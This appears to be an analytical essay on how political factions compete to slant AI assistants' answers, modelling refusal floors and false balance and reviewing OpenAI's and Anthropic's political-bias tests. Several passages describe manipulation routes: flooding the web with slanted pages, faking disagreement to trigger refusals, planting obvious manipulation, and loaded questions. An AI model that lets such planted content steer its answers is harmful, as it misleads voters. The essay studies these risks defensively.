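The standard model predicts that a small floor will save the factions money without making the answers less slanted. Each faction cares about its total weight, which is x1 + h for faction 1, and the lab supplies h for free. Each therefore aims for the same total as before and pays only for the rest. If the stakes are again 200 and 100, those totals are 44.4 and 22.2. The table shows the model's results for several floors, with the floor interpreted as a chance of refusal in the last two columns.

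| Floor (h) | Faction 1 spends | Faction 2 spends | p1 | Refusals | Faction 1's share of the answers that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 0.67 | 0% | 67% |
| 10 | 34.4 | 12.2 | 0.67 | 30% | 74% |
| 20 | 24.4 | 2.2 | 0.67 | 60% | 92% |
| 30 | 17.5 | 0 | 0.61 | 77% | 100% |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% | – |

Until h reaches 22.2, each faction cuts its spending by h, so p1 stays at 0.67. Above that level, faction 2 spends nothing, and the floor begins to reduce faction 1's lead. When h reaches 50, a quarter of faction 1's stake, neither faction spends anything and the answer is even.

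Yu cites work by Franke and colleagues, who found that head starts usually fail to maximise effort because they partly replace it. That is a drawback for someone running a sales competition, but a lab may welcome less spending on slanted pages. Both factions also gain, because a floor of 20 saves each of them 20 without reducing its share of the prize. Their approval is therefore not evidence that the policy has made the lab's answers fairer.

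A lab that tested the policy too early could also draw the wrong conclusion. If it introduced a floor of 20 while the factions were still spending 44.4 and 22.2, faction 1's share would fall from 67% to 60%, but it would return to 67% once the factions adjusted their budgets, which might take until the next election.

When the floor takes the form of refusals, the answers voters still get are more one-sided than before the lab adopted the policy. At h = 20, the assistant refuses 60% of the time, and 92% of its other replies favour faction 1. Counting each refusal as half a win for each side hides this increase in one-sidedness.

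Lowering decisiveness reduces the slant at once because it makes a lead in spending worth less. With the same stakes, cutting r from 1 to 0.5 lowers faction 1's share to 59%. To get the same result with a floor, the lab would need an h of about 34, which as a refusal policy would mean refusing 83% of the time. The lab would also need to know the stakes to choose h. If the answer were worth ten times as much to both factions, a floor of 34 would not change their shares.

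A lab can avoid this problem by guaranteeing each side a share of the answer instead of a fixed weight, like the earlier policy of reserving three of nine pages for each side. Suppose it guarantees each side 20% and divides the other 60% according to spending. Faction 1's share falls to 60%, and the factions spend 26.7 and 13.3. Neither can adjust its budget to win back what it lost, and the result doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Refusing a fixed 40% of the time has the same effect, as long as a refusal is still worth half the prize to each side.

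That last assumption often fails. A candidate facing an accusation may be happy for the assistant to refuse, while the accuser wants an answer. If a refusal is worth 80% of the prize to faction 2 and 20% to faction 1, and h is 10, faction 1 spends 40.4 and faction 2 spends 6.2. Faction 1's overall share, including its part of the refusals, is still 67%, because each side again cuts its spending by whatever the refusals are worth to it.

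If a refusal is worth nothing to either side, faction 1 spends slightly more under the same policy than it would without refusals (48.5 instead of 44.4), while faction 2 cuts its spending to 14.3. Two candidates who both need publicity might respond this way. Together, the factions save only about 4, compared with 20 when a refusal is worth half the prize to each.

### False balance

A lab loses little by giving each side a minimum weight on a question of values, but doing so on a factual question dilutes the evidence. Suppose independent researchers have produced 90 units of evidence that meat production adds substantially to warming and 10 units that it does not. An assistant that followed the evidence would give the first view 90% of the weight. If the lab adds a floor of 50 units to each side, the first view gets 140 out of 200, or 70%, and a reader would think the question far more open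 than it is.

In that example, the evidence comes from people who don't adjust their work to suit the assistant. When factions supply the evidence, a small floor does less harm. Suppose two factions each have a stake of 100 and faction 1 has an evidence advantage (a) of 4. Each spends 16, and faction 1 gets 80% of the answers. Floors of up to 16 leave that share unchanged, because both sides spend less. A floor of 50, which was just large enough to even out the contest between stakes of 200 and 100, cuts the share to 65%. A floor large enough to cancel an advantage in money therefore also cancels much of an advantage in evidence.

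The two yardsticks lead to the same conclusion. The next table starts from an even split and holds the other side's spending fixed.

| Policy | After spending doubles | After evidence doubles |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 67% | 67% |
| Floor equal to each side's starting spending | 60% | 60% |
| Floor four times as large | 55% | 55% |
| Refusal every time | 50% | 50% |
| r = 0.5, discounting volume but not quality | 59% | 67% |

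A moderate floor reduces spending sensitivity about as much as halving r does, but it reduces evidence sensitivity by the same amount.

Newspapers made a similar mistake before assistants existed. *Balance as Bias* (2004), by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff, examined climate coverage in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. The reporters were following a professional rule about fairness, and most did not want to mislead anyone.

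A lab can limit the harm by applying the floor only to the part of a question that depends on values, such as whether to restrict meat consumption. Factions will try to influence which parts the lab treats as depending on values.

### Why a faction might want silence

A faction with weak evidence gains when a lab starts treating a factual question as open. In the example with an evidence advantage of 4, faction 2 spends 16 to get 20% of the answers, worth 20, for a net gain of 4. If the lab refused to answer, faction 2 would get half the prize, worth 50, without spending anything to influence answers. It would therefore spend up to 46 to make the lab refuse. Faction 1's net gain would fall from 64 to 50, so it would spend at most 14 to prevent the refusal, less than a third as much.

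In 1969, an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that doubt was the company's product, because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. The company only had to keep people unsure whether cigarettes were safe.

A faction could make a topic look divisive to an assistant by publishing rebuttals on many sites or by organising complaints to the lab. It might also trigger a refusal by planting obvious manipulation.

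Balanced answers reward fringe groups in a similar way. Suppose a faction with a stake of 200 is unopposed on a question until the lab recognises a fringe group as the other side and sets h at 20. The fringe group then gets 32% of the answers without spending anything, which would give it a strong reason to seek the same recognition on other questions.

To resist manipulation, a lab should decide which topics get a refusal or a guaranteed minimum of coverage for each side without counting how many pages dispute them. Refusing to say whom to vote for is fairly safe, because the rule covers every race and a campaign cannot trigger it for one opponent. A rule to refuse whenever sources disagree is much easier to exploit, since a single new site can create the disagreement.

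Refusal also doesn't stop people from wanting an answer. Suppose faction 1 outspends faction 2 by two to one, and an assistant with an r of 0.5 would give faction 1 59% of the answers. If the assistant refuses, 60% of users try another source where r is 2 and faction 1 gets 80%, while the rest remain evenly divided. Faction 1 then ends up with 68% overall. With these invented numbers, refusing gives faction 1 a larger share than answering would if more than about 29% of users look elsewhere. Refusal would work better if the other sources were harder to influence than the assistant.

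A lab can reduce this risk by telling users where to look, as xAI did when it had Grok send people to Vote.gov. That works for ballot deadlines because an official page has the answer. If an assistant declines to say which candidate has the better plan for rents, the lab might have it link to both candidates' own sites, since that question has no official answer.

### OpenAI's rules and its test for bias

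OpenAI treats unjustified refusal as a kind of bias. It publishes a description of how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. An earlier version described refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. The October 2026 version keeps objectivity as a strong default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not guess that they want one. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

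The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also lists third-party manipulation as a source of risk, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The old list covered misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. An honest campaign site that is the only source on a race can slant an answer as much as a planted web page, but only the planted page is a clear case of third-party manipulation.

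OpenAI set out its test for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative wording. Another model grades the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the slant of the user's question
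- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Refusals were rare, and the more common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplified language.

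OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Because most replies have nothing to do with politics, the rate among political replies could be much higher. If one reply in a thousand were political, up to a tenth of the political replies could show bias without exceeding OpenAI's figure.

Strongly worded liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative ones did. A faction that can persuade people to ask loaded questions could exploit this without publishing anything for the assistant to retrieve.

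### Anthropic's test and the other labs

Anthropic wants Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". The consensus condition should keep Claude from presenting opposing views on settled facts. But it also gives factions a reason to make a consensus look doubtful, since Claude would then include their views. OpenAI's test has the same weakness, because it penalises one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist.

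For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay supporting one party's healthcare policy and an essay supporting the other's. A pair of replies counted as even-handed if the model gave both sides similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic also recorded how often replies acknowledged opposing views.

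| Model | Even-handedness | Replies that acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 31% or less |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 31% or less |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

The two columns measure different things. A model that writes an equally forceful essay for each party is perfectly even-handed, even if neither essay expresses any doubt. But most users ask for only one essay, so they see only one side. Refusals were uncommon, ranging from nearly zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

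Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which could have favoured its own models. To check this, it had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human raters in a similar test. Claude and GPT-5 differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed even though one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

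Both labs' rules allow slanted assistants to be built on their models. Anthropic does not require developers who build on Claude to follow its standards of even-handedness, as long as they obey its usage policy, so a faction could offer the public its own partisan assistant. That seems less harmful than slanting Claude itself, if the assistant's users know whose it is.

Google has relied more on refusal. Before the 2024 votes, it began restricting its chatbot's answers about elections, and in October 2026 Gemini declined seven of NPR's 37 questions. Gemini's high score for even-handedness may not reflect those restrictions, because Anthropic tested the model without Google's system prompt.

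xAI describes its aim for Grok as seeking the truth, which suggests stating conclusions instead of balancing views. In the model's terms, that means having no floor, so the answer responds fully to evidence but also to money. Grok 4's score of 96% shows that xAI's approach need not produce an obvious lean. But the score describes Grok on the day of the test, and Musk had an earlier answer changed overnight.

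### Why an even-handed assistant can still follow the money

These tests measure whether a model leans to one side, not how far its answers move when one side spends more. OpenAI excluded behaviour tied to web search from its test because search relies on separate systems for finding and selecting sources. Campaigns mainly try to influence those systems.

An assistant could get a perfect score for even-handedness and still favour whichever side publishes more. Tullock's basic formula is even-handed, since swapping the two factions' budgets would swap their shares, a property economists call *anonymity*. But it gives the larger share to whichever side spends more.

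A lab could combine the paired requests with the earlier test of spending sensitivity, in which it doubles the number of one side's pages. If the replies to both requests became more favorable to that side, the assistant would be responding to the volume of pages, even if its replies had been balanced at the start. Repeating the test with the other side's pages doubled would show whether both factions can shift its replies equally.

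### Whether neutrality is possible

Tests of this kind assume that a neutral answer exists, or at least that some answers are more neutral than others. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. People disagree about what counts as neutral, and training data, algorithms and users all introduce biases. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they conclude that labs should try to approximate it. They propose eight techniques, which apply to a single response, to all of one system's output, or to all the models in use.

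When factions compete to influence assistants, it matters whether balance is measured in each answer or across the whole market. If half of all assistants leaned left and half leaned right, the market might look balanced even though no single answer was. That would protect people who consult several assistants, but most people probably use one, and a faction could concentrate on the assistant that undecided voters prefer.

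Governments can also define neutrality to suit themselves. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that President Trump's order against biased AI defines bias partly by the government's own positions on contested issues. This supports Fisher and colleagues' claim that neutrality is subjective, but it also gives labs a reason to adopt a definition that no single party controls.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) defines neutrality as "maximum equal approval." Under this definition, an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side approves. This is a rival to the view of Fisher and colleagues, whose paper appeared a month later. The paper acknowledges that no answer is perfect, but labs can measure approval with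 a survey.

Factions could still manipulate such a survey, although publishing more pages would not directly change its result. Suppose 70% of each side approves of a balanced answer. If faction 1 persuades its followers to reject it, their approval might fall to 50%, and the two sides' approval would no longer be equal. An answer that leans towards faction 1 and gets 60% from each side would then count as neutral. The definition also lets each side veto facts it dislikes, so it suits questions of values better than questions of fact.

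A lab can test whether factions' spending changes its assistant's answers without first deciding which answers are neutral. Two people who disagree about whether an answer on immigration leans left can agree that it moved ten points to the right after one side doubled its output. Even if Fisher and colleagues are right that no answer is truly neutral, a lab can still keep factions from changing the answer by spending money.

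Harrison (2025) describes the Stanford-led study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in popular models. When the researchers prompted models to be more neutral, more users trusted the answers. This gives labs a commercial reason to balance their answers, but people may also trust a balanced answer to a factual question even when all the evidence is on one side.
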